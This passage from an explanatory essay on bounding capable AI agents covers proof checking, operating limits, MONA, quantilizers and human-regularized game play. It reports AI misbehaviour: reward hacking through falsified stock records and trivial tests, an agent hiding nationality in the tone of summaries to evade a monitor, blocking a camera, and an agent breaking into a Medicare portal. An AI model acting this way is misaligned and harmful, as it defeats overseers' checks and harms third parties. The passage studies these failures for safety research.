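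Better predictions also allow a smaller safety margin. Suppose the air must stay below 27°C and the errors in the system's predictions are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The system makes 105,120 five-minute decisions a year. To exceed the limit only about once a year, it has to aim 4.3 standard deviations, or about 2.1°C, below 27°C. If more data halves the standard deviation, the margin shrinks to about 1.1°C, so the system can run the building warmer and use less energy. A system kept within a limit can therefore provide more benefit as people or their models get better at predicting results, even if nobody understands its methods any better.

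In 2022 DeepMind researchers reported that a similar controller had cut energy use by about 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial facilities. These figures don't show that the limits there were stricter, because the buildings and the older controls they replaced were different. Both sets of results are old for AI and come from systems that did a single job.

That job suits limits on results unusually well. Engineers know what can go wrong with cooling, sensors show a rise in temperature within minutes, and control can return to the old rules at once. The hospital has none of these advantages with the blood thinner that causes internal bleeding a year later. A limit on readmissions would not restrain the agent until patients came back, and by then the agent might have switched every ward to the drug. To enforce the limit in time, someone would have to predict the bleeding before the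 agent ordered the drug, and the hospital was hoping to delegate without needing that kind of foresight.

### Proofs nobody expected

An AI system can look for a mathematical proof by any method, and a program such as Lean then checks whether each step follows, so mathematicians don't have to wait for a bad result or predict one. Requiring a valid proof excludes almost nothing of value, since an invalid proof is worth little, so r is close to 1. Mathematicians also keep the proof, which Arbital's provability machine would have discarded. The same kind of check let people rely on Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries without reading them.

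The check has to work even if the system that wrote the proof is trying to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For these, it recommends that someone trustworthy first write a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The AI then submits its own file with the same theorem and a proof. A tool called comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where malicious code can do no damage. It checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they depend on, which would catch an AI that redefined a symbol to make the theorem easier. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that several independently written checkers accept it.

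Lean cannot determine whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove. Suppose an engineer wants to show that an infusion pump never exceeds its maximum dose, but enters the maximum in micrograms where the software counts milligrams. An AI could then produce a valid proof about a pump that can deliver a thousand times too much. The person who writes the statement needs to understand it, even if nobody needs to understand the proof.

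The checker is also software and can have faults. *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), an update released in July 2026, fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. Comparator did not prevent this. A second checker, written by other people, had a different flaw instead, and a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers still make cheating harder, because an attacker has to find a fault in each of them. But people who rely on a checker to contain a superhuman agent also rely on the agent not finding such faults before people do.

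### A valid theorem and the encryption in use

Some theorems have practical effects that the checker doesn't examine. Specialists worked out the main consequences of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and these mostly concerned other theorems, but a result about encryption can affect anyone who sends a message.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, which could break most older encryption if built large enough. Two US standards for post-quantum cryptography, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes them faster. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches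 Cloudflare, a large internet company.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found. Three of them support the security of lattice encryption. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that uses the extra structure of certain lattice problems to solve them much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Lean verified the proofs against formal statements of the results, and AI models compared those statements with the papers.

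None of this settled whether anyone's messages were at risk. For lattices built from a fixed number of components, each of size n, the algorithm takes about

n^O(log n) = 2^O((log n)²)

steps. The letter O hides a constant, which the theorem doesn't specify. The standards use n = 256, whose logarithm to base 2 is 8. If the constant were 1, and if nothing else added to the cost, an attack would take about 2^64 steps, which would be alarming. If it were 16, an attack would take about 2^1024 steps, which no computer could ever complete. The theorem is equally true in both cases.

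It took a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to work out how much computation the attack would need in practice. Anthropic showed the results to several of them on November 16, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but designers strengthen these standards by adding components while keeping n at 256. The panel advised organisations to continue adopting the standards, since the older encryption they replace is much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and recommended combining systems based on different mathematics so that one discovery can't break them all.

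Others had to assess the results themselves. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote that the standards' strength needed reassessing but that their users should do nothing yet, because changing keys in a hurry could lead to a mistake that exposes data. On December 3, NIST (2026), the agency responsible for the standards, announced that it had assessed the results and was still confident in the standards. In the two weeks before publication, rumours about the results had already led people on social media to claim falsely that someone had broken RSA encryption.

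The review delayed publication by two weeks but preserved most of the benefit, since researchers still got all four papers. The checker limited the AI to valid proofs, while the panel judged a valid proof's effects on the world, which nobody had fixed in advance. The hospital's pharmacists likewise confirm a supplier's price and then consider how a large order would affect the market.

The two weeks were enough because the attack was impractical. If it had worked on existing hardware, the panel could have confirmed the danger but not removed it, since replacing encryption across the internet takes years. On December 2, US security agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. If more such disclosures follow,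 assessments like the panel's will become routine.

### Harms that nobody listed

In item 29 of *AGI Ruin*, a list MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that people can't inspect an AI's output to tell whether its final consequences will be good, because the output first passes through the real world, which is huge and not fully known to people.

The argument is too strong as a claim about every output. A cooling setting also acts on the real world, but mainly through pipes and fans that engineers understand, and the operators can watch the temperature instead of inspecting the setting. The argument is much more convincing when an output can affect almost anything, as an email or a published theorem can. People who set limits on the results of such outputs have to name the harms in advance, and the agent is free to cause any harm they leave out.

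The hospital could try to avoid gaps with a broad limit such as "harm no patient". That covers the blood thinner, the shortages and everything else, but nobody can measure it quickly enough to stop an order. "No ward has less than a week's stock" is easy to measure, but an agent could meet it while doing other kinds of harm. Because broad limits are hard to enforce, people often end up writing many narrow ones, which gradually reduces the agent's freedom. If fifty limits each ruled out 2% of the good plans, independently of one another, only 36% of those plans would remain. The loss of benefit might be much smaller, because an agent that loses its best plan can often find another almost as good.

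An agent can also meet a limit on a measurement without meeting the limit people had in mind. In item 19, Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows a rule for judging a webcam picture that only a safe world could satisfy. The hospital's agent might keep recorded stock above a week's supply by entering drugs when it orders them instead of when they arrive. Engineers can reduce this risk with checks the agent can't alter, such as having a nurse count the boxes, but each extra count takes time.

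Agents that work on the internet can also harm people who had no part in setting their limits. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It gained access to public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) describes the contents as aggregate data about health spending and gives the date as July 18. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese believed at that stage that the agent had not reached any personal information.

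This breach apparently would not have violated a limit that named only the most obvious harm, exposing patients' records. It would have violated a rule against entering computer systems without permission, and writing that rule takes no unusual foresight. The case is therefore better evidence that people must enforce limits on an agent than that they can't think of the right ones. It also shows how slowly people can learn of a result. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that officials were furious because OpenAI took months to disclose the breach. The Australian government had no chance to step in, whereas the operators of a cooling system can do so after five minutes.

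### Limiting what the agent is able to do

If people can't list every harm, they might instead build an agent that lacks the abilities needed to cause the worst ones. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz develops this idea. A Bounded AI would have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, and would obey limits there too.

The proposal rests on Mateusz's conjecture that some *capability profiles*, the combinations of things that an AI system does well or badly, fall in a "Goldilocks Zone". A system in this zone would be strong enough to provide a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence, but not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe that people can't interrupt. It would be very good at some things and fairly poor at others. An AI that researches drugs, for example, needs to be good at chemistry but doesn't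 need to be good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers.

His example of a system already in the zone is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It could remove some of the bottlenecks in biological research, and it won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own. A predicted shape does nothing until someone uses it, so much of AlphaFold's benefit, and any harm, depends on what biologists do next. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be very valuable, but it leaves open whether narrow systems could provide most of the benefits that people hope for from superhuman agents.

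Mateusz asks how large a system's effects can get, both inside and outside its domain, and whether people can interrupt them. People usually have less control outside the domain, so he wants stricter limits on effects there. Interruption is a backup for uncertainty about the limits. It works only if people can notice bad effects before they become unacceptable and still prevent the rest.

One of his illustrations shows how limits on results can turn into limits on methods. An AI laboratory assistant searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs. Someone outside the system checks each experiment for safety, and promising drugs go through long trials on animals and people. These safeguards leave the assistant free to propose something new. But he also suggests biasing its search towards drugs similar to those people have already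 tested. That would make the results easier to predict, but it would exclude many of the drugs that a superhuman researcher might be most useful for finding.

He calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that can do unacceptable damage. He thinks such domains are common and gives medical research, self-driving cars and psychotherapy as examples. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about separating abilities. In item 8 of the list from MIRI, he argues that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any way of driving a red car also works for a blue one.

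AlphaFold is a fair counterexample to the general form of that argument, since learning to predict proteins hasn't made it good at persuasion. It is a weaker counterexample for general-purpose models. Mateusz cited the uneven abilities of models in early 2025, such as one that could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe, and he was unsure how long this unevenness would last. By late 2026 Claude models were proving theorems, repairing software and finding attacks on encryption. Developers can still build narrow systems, but they may have to do so on purpose and give up the convenience of one model that does everything. Mateusz leaves open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists, how large it is, and whether a system would stay in it as it learned.

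He also concedes that people must understand a domain well enough to be sure that the system's effects will stay within limits or that they can interrupt those effects. This excludes domains that people still understand poorly and where a mistake could be disastrous, such as his example of AI alignment research. That exclusion matters because Christiano expected such research to be one of the main ways in which AI systems reduce the danger from other AI systems. A Bounded AI could still do the parts that people can reliably oversee or verify, such as proving a theorem they have stated, but people would have to decide which theorem, if proved, would show that a powerful AI system is safe.

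## Designs that keep an agent to foreseeable or familiar plans

Developers who can't list every harm, and can't tell in advance which abilities are dangerous, can instead change how an agent arrives at its plans. They might train it to learn only plans that people find sensible, or have it choose among plans that people already make. Both designs deliberately give up some novelty in the agent's plans.

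### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. This can produce *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward by means its designers would reject if they understood them.

Suppose the hospital's agent earns a reward for money saved and a penalty whenever recorded stock runs low. It first proposes a new stock form that counts drugs as in stock as soon as someone orders them. A month later it starts delaying deliveries to save money. The form saves nothing by itself, but it hides the shortage, so the agent avoids the penalty. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*, and contrast it with single-step reward hacking, such as flattering a user in one reply. They expect the multi-step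 kind to be much harder to detect, because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that nobody understands.

Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, aᵢ the agent's action and r the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) × r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j = i + 1, …, T

Here E is the expected value, T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Because the formula sums rewards over time, next month's savings count in favour of today's stock form.

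MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the sum with a forecast. The agent looks for the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an *overseer*, the person or system that judges the agent's actions, and reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later.

Suppose the stock form would eventually earn the agent 10 points and renegotiating a contract would earn it 6. Ordinary training favours the form. Under MONA, the pharmacist overseeing the agent gives the renegotiation 5 points because she can see how it would save money, and gives the form 1 point because she can't see what it is for. The agent therefore learns to renegotiate. This works even if she doesn't suspect a trick, as long as she rates its first step below the first step of an honest plan. The agent can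 still learn plans that take months, because she rewards promising first steps, but those plans depend on her foresight rather than the agent's.

Her approval must not depend on the actual outcome. If she waited to see the savings before approving the form, the agent would be rewarded for the trick. But she can take as long as she likes to make her forecast, and she can ask the agent to explain its idea.

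MONA removes the reward for learning certain plans but leaves every action available, unlike an operating envelope, which stops an agent from taking certain actions. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that a MONA agent gains from influencing its present situation, reward and approval, but not from influencing later ones. It therefore still has a reason to make a bad step look good to the overseer.

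An agent trained this way can become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward that a human expert would go on to earn after it. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that always picks the action with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert in every situation, and usually better. Perfect imitation would only equal the expert. This conclusion assumes that the reward measures what people want and that the forecasts are right.

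### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, and another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program and received a reward for passing those tests.

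Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, and then a program that always gave that answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

Filan, the podcast host, asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner thinks the model that scored the tests also gave slightly higher scores to thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. So MONA's success here probably relied on the scoring model rating trivial tests at least slightly lower. Similarly, if the pharmacist had rated the stock form and the renegotiation equally,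 the agent's choice would have depended on which it tended to try first.

MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. The agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, so the researchers penalized long programs to discourage this.

In the second setting, the model reviewed invented loan applications in which an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to summarize each application without revealing nationality and then decide from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality.

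The agent under ordinary training scored almost perfectly, which should have been impossible without using nationality, but the monitor rarely flagged it. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but stressed how little money an English teacher with identical finances had left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made almost no difference to its score.

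In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before they began training it. If so, the hiding doesn't depend on a penalty, and it could appear in agents that developers never trained against a monitor.

The third setting is a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera watches the hole and ends the game after the first box. But an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera's view with a box and then scores twice. To produce the approval, the researchers calculated how much reward a well-behaved agent would earn from each position onward. Blocking the camera doesn't increase that amount, because a well-behaved agent would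 still push in only one box. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

A fourth setting, in which two agents could collude in auctions, was inconclusive because the agents did not settle on collusion even under ordinary training. In the other three, the researchers deliberately made cheating possible and easy to see. The results show that MONA can prevent multi-step cheating that ordinary training produces, but they don't show how common such cheating is in real work, or how MONA would compare with ordinary training on tasks with an accurate reward.

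### Looking more steps ahead

On the grid, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from 1, which is MONA, to 50, which is ordinary training. With a short horizon, the agent behaved as intended. It began to cheat once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second point, first from positions where the reward was close and eventually from all positions.

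The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, because it had to make up for the overseer's mistakes. Cheating still began at about the same horizon, so the safe range narrowed. Lindner remembers that roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked, and that the errors did less damage than he had expected. He also calls random error fairly benign. An overseer who consistently overrates the same sort of step could do more harm, since the agent would learn to keep taking that step.

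A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Because such cases exist, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of reward hacking. They still think an agent is much less likely to find a long, multi-step hack by accident than by planning.

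### Six ways to produce approval

How much an agent can learn under MONA, and how safely, depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six sources, roughly from the safest to the one that depends most on outcomes:

1. The overseer predicts how well she could finish the task herself after the agent's step.
2. She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
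3. She passes the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. She finishes the task herself, in a realistic simulation or in the real world, and bases her approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and she bases her approval on the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and she calculates her approval from its rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

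The first source is the most restrictive, because a pharmacist who could not organise a morning of shared infusion vials herself would give the idea no credit. With the second, she only has to see why the idea would help, so the agent can learn plans that she recognises as useful but could not have found. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

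From the third source onwards, an agent can earn approval for results that the overseer doesn't understand. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary contains a hidden clue to nationality and bet that the agent will score well. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders bet that way. Something similar happened when the researchers based approval on the decisions that an unchanging copy of the model made from the summaries. The agent learned to convey nationality through tone, which influenced the copy's decisions.

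Most overseers will also be less accurate than the one on the grid, which calculated its forecasts exactly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when a program has to learn to forecast. He first confirmed the original contrast using results that DeepMind had released, so he verified its analysis but didn't add a second training run. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while for MONA with a perfect overseer the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

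For the new test, Heath trained one classifier to estimate how likely a move was to be part of the intended behaviour and another to estimate how likely it was to be part of cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run with this learned overseer, the agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most versions only once, so the gap between 99.9% and 11.9% isn't a reliable measure of the effect of an imperfect overseer. An agent that rarely finishes the task also has few opportunities to cheat at it. With more training, it might have learned to do the task properly, to cheat, or some of each. The test does show that developers can't assume they will get the 99.9% achieved with a perfect overseer.

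### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had criticized this kind of training in a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. Filan put one of Ngo's examples to Lindner. An AI is writing a book, and an overseer rates the first paragraph by predicting how the book will turn out. She expects it to sell well. The book will in fact be pro-AI propaganda, but she either doesn't realise this or has been won over by it. She therefore rewards the first paragraph for leading to a result she would reject if she understood it. *Non-myopia stories*, a later forum post, lists Ngo's point under objectives that are "implicitly non-myopic". The training looks only one step ahead, but the overseer's ratings reintroduce the long-term goal.

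Lindner agrees that a harmful long plan could score best under MONA. He doubts that training would find it, because training changes an agent gradually and the first steps towards such a plan usually look strange or useless to the overseer. Filan responds with a deliberately unrealistic case in which small changes are enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer foresees that it will make her feel good and give it a high rating, so she gives it a high rating now. Each slightly stronger version then earns a slightly higher rating. Lindner replies that the outcome is influencing the approval in this case, as it does with a prediction market.

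They agreed that an overseer is at risk when they can predict the high reward but not the harmful method the agent will use to get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the step, and one who foresees both the reward and the method can refuse. Lindner thinks that when a person makes the forecast, they are unlikely to foresee the reward without the method.

Filan's best counterexample is delegation. An AI might propose setting up a company or writing a program to pursue some goal, and the overseer could be confident that this would succeed without knowing how. The hospital's agent could propose hiring a purchasing firm that keeps a tenth of whatever it saves. The pharmacist would have good reason to expect savings, but she couldn't tell whether the firm would achieve them by letting wards run short. Organisations often make arrangements like this, so Lindner's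 answer seems too optimistic for them. She could refuse to approve any step that delegates work, but Filan points out that delegation is hard to define, since even talking to a friend can set another mind working on a goal.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that the method offers no guarantees. They also worry that an agent may already have long-term goals that its rewards didn't give it, and could use a single step to commit itself to a course that serves those goals. MONA gives an agent no reason to acquire such goals, but it doesn't remove existing ones.

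### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns neither harmful plans nor excellent plans that nobody understands, because the method can't distinguish between them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between an agent's ability to do excellent new things and the strength of people's evidence that its actions will turn out well. They think AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn under MONA. In 2025 they advised developers not to use the method yet, because the systems of the time could not do enough damage to justify the loss of ability.

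The loss from using MONA depends partly on how good the reward is. In Go the rules define winning exactly, so ordinary training has no faulty reward to exploit and MONA can only make the player weaker. The same is true of searching for proofs with a reliable checker. In the programming experiment the reward was faulty, and MONA improved the programs. The hospital is closer to the programming experiment, because "money saved" leaves out most of what its patients care about.

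Forecasting also takes work that isn't needed in ordinary training. When the agent makes an offer to a supplier, the pharmacist has to rate the offer straight away, whereas in ordinary training the rating can wait until the supplier answers. She could give fewer ratings if each covered a longer piece of work. Lindner recommends making each step as long as possible without letting the agent do catastrophic or irreversible damage within it. For example, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. As agents get more capable, they can do more damage in an hour, so the steps have to get shorter and the overseer has more work to do.

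The value that survives still exceeds the foreseeable share, s, because an agent trained with MONA can work faster than people and can propose new ideas and explain them until the overseer sees their merit. Lindner believes such agents could become much better than people at research, though he doesn't claim they would match the best results of ordinary training with a good reward. Filan suggested measuring the difference by training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, then seeing how far the student surpasses its overseer. Go would suit this test well because anyone can play the trained program against unrestricted ones.

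### Choosing among familiar plans

A *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, relies on what people usually do rather than on what an overseer understands. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI told to make money on the stock market. If the AI maximises its winnings, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer instead starts with a distribution of familiar plans, such as one that weights each plan by how likely a person would be to carry it out. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 100%, it behaves like the people it was modelled on. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only plans people might conceivably choose.

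Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the familiar distribution. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1:

Q(a) = D(a)/q for plans in the top fraction, and Q(a) = 0 for the rest

A plan on the borderline gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than D(a)/q. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was before. If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and h(a) is never negative, then multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

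Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent chose plans as people do. The limit is 10 times as much harm when q is 10%, and 100 times when q is 1%. If the hospital's buyers cause an expected $2,000 of harm a year, a quantilizer with q at 1% causes at most an expected $200,000 a year. Nobody has to know what the harms are, because the agent doesn't use h to choose a plan.

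The same factor of 1/q limits how much more likely the quantilizer can make a good plan. If people would choose a brilliant plan with a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q set to 1% would choose it with a probability of at most one in ten million. An agent that picked a new plan every day would take at least 27,000 years, on average, to reach it. The hospital could make the plan likely by lowering q to about one in a billion, but an equally rare disaster could then become just as likely.

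The cap hardly matters for more ordinary improvements. If the buyers' plans save $1 million a year on average and the best 1% of them save $3 million, a quantilizer with q at 1% saves $3 million, well below the $100 million the cap allows. The design keeps nearly all the value of good plans that people sometimes make, but loses almost all the value of plans they practically never make.

The limit on harm is also a worst case, since harm rises by the full factor only if all the harmful plans are in the top fraction. If harm were unrelated to the score, it wouldn't rise at all. For the hospital, the increase is probably somewhere in between, since some plans save money by running down stocks. Taylor proved that no other way of choosing gets a higher expected score while offering the same protection.

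A simple approximation is to sample 100 plans from a model of human buyers and carry out the one with the highest score. The chance that a particular plan appears among the 100 is at most 100 × D(a), so the same cap applies.

### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the familiar plans are safe on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple, but asks where a trusted distribution comes from and how to choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is disastrous and has the highest score. As q falls from 1% to 0.01%, the measured score keeps improving, but the chance that the agent picks the disastrous plan rises from 1% to 100%.

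The second assumption is that whatever the score leaves out can only make a plan worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes a plan's true value as its score U plus an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part is never positive and people's own plans lose k on average through it, then

expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q

If the score can also leave out benefits, without any limit on their size, the guarantee fails. Suppose half the buyers' plans keep a local supplier in business, an unmeasured benefit of $1 million, and the other half do $1 million of unmeasured damage. These effects average zero, so the buyers look harmless. But if the damaging plans have the higher scores, a quantilizer with q at 50% chooses only damaging plans. Carey proves that in this situation only plain imitation has a guarantee.

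The guarantee also covers only a single choice. If an agent makes ten choices in a row with q at 10%, each can become 10 times more likely, so a particular sequence can become 10^10 times more likely. The hospital's two hundred antibiotic orders were this kind of sequence, an unfamiliar series made up of familiar orders. The agent can avoid this problem by choosing one complete plan for the whole period, but then it needs a distribution of complete plans, and people have made far fewer of those. The guarantee also requires that a plan do no more harm when the agent carries it out than when a person does. A plan to "buy whenever the price falls" has different effects when the agent trades a thousand times faster than a person.

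Sources disagree about what happens when a quantilizer delegates. MIRI argues that it will avoid handing its work to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the familiar distribution. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too. Both can be right, because the quantilizer's choice depends on the distribution. Few people in 2015 would have handed their purchasing to a powerful optimizer, but a distribution based on how companies work in 2026 might include many that do.

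Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with faulty scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its score for leaning forward, so an agent that maximised the score leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human games. They did better than the maximisers at the true task in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 1%. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help, perhaps partly because the agents only approximated the distribution they were meant to follow.

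*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a more favourable result for agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few situations. The agent explores, then settles at random in one of the situations where the observed reward is above a threshold. If one situation in 10,000 is faulty, the threshold is 1 − √(1/10,000), or 99% of the maximum. The agent does nearly as well as possible if genuinely good situations greatly outnumber faulty ones. That assumption is reasonable for places where a robot might find something useful, but less safe for plans that a superhuman agent has searched through for the highest score.

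Filan guesses that quantilizers would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner sees no clear winner, since developers can make either design stricter or looser. The two designs also exclude different plans. A MONA agent could learn to share infusion vials, because a pharmacist sees at once why that saves money, but a quantilizer would rarely choose to if hardly any buyers had done so. A quantilizer might well copy a common purchasing habit that nobody can justify, while a MONA agent would get little approval for it. Neither is likely to buy the expensive antibiotic, because that purchase is both unusual and hard to understand.

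### Game players held close to human play

Games give some idea of how strong an agent can be while it stays close to what people do. Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first trained a model to imitate human players. They then let a program search for better moves, with a penalty for departing from the model. If V(a) is the estimated value of a move and D(a) is the probability that a person would play it, a program of this kind chooses its probabilities π to maximise

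expected V − λ × KL(π‖D)

The KL divergence measures how far π is from D, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the solution, π(a) is proportional to D(a) × e^(V(a)/λ).

Like a quantilizer, this method multiplies the probability that people would play a move by a limited factor. If V is the chance of winning, no move can become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely, which is about 22,000 times when λ is 0.1. In practice the change is usually much smaller. Suppose people play a certain move once in 10,000 times, and it raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points over the usual moves. With λ at 0.1, the program plays it about once in 6,000 times, or 1.6 times as often as people do. So a program can get stronger by avoiding common mistakes and still almost never play a brilliant rare move.

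In chess and Go, this method predicted human moves more accurately than imitation alone and also played better. Jacob and colleagues also tried it in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, using a version without messages between players. It predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and played substantially better. Up to a point, these programs became stronger without becoming less human-like.

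Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered two versions of an agent called Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both averaged a higher score than every other participant who played more than two games. In the same year Meta's Cicero, which negotiated with other players in writing, played 40 games in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Agents kept close to human play can therefore outscore most or all of their human opponents.

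Diplomacy is a favourable case because staying close to human play helps an agent there, apart from any safety benefit. A player needs allies, and people find it hard to cooperate with someone whose moves make no sense to them. Familiar play has no such advantage in chess and Go, where beating an imitator of ordinary players is much easier than matching the best unrestricted programs. These results show that familiar play leaves room for a lot of improvement over people. They don't show what fraction of superhuman strength an agent keeps when it stays close to human play, and a fraction measured in a game would not carry over directly to the hospital's savings.

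Closeness to human behaviour is also an imperfect measure of safety outside games. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an action's distance from a familiar policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous, hard to supervise, or surprising it is. A harmless new way of sorting the drug cupboard might be very far from anything the staff have done. One more order for the usual antibiotic would be very close to what they have done, but could do harm if the wholesaler is nearly out of stock.

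## How tight a bound should be: results from the economics of delegation

Quantilizers and the game programs that stay close to human play each have a setting that trades safety for ability, but developers have no general rule for choosing it. Economists can calculate the best value for a simpler problem, in which an organisation leaves decisions to someone who knows more than it does but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. The organisation can't base pay on the agent's choices, so it can only control which actions it permits. Economists call the permitted actions the *delegation set*, which works like an operating envelope.

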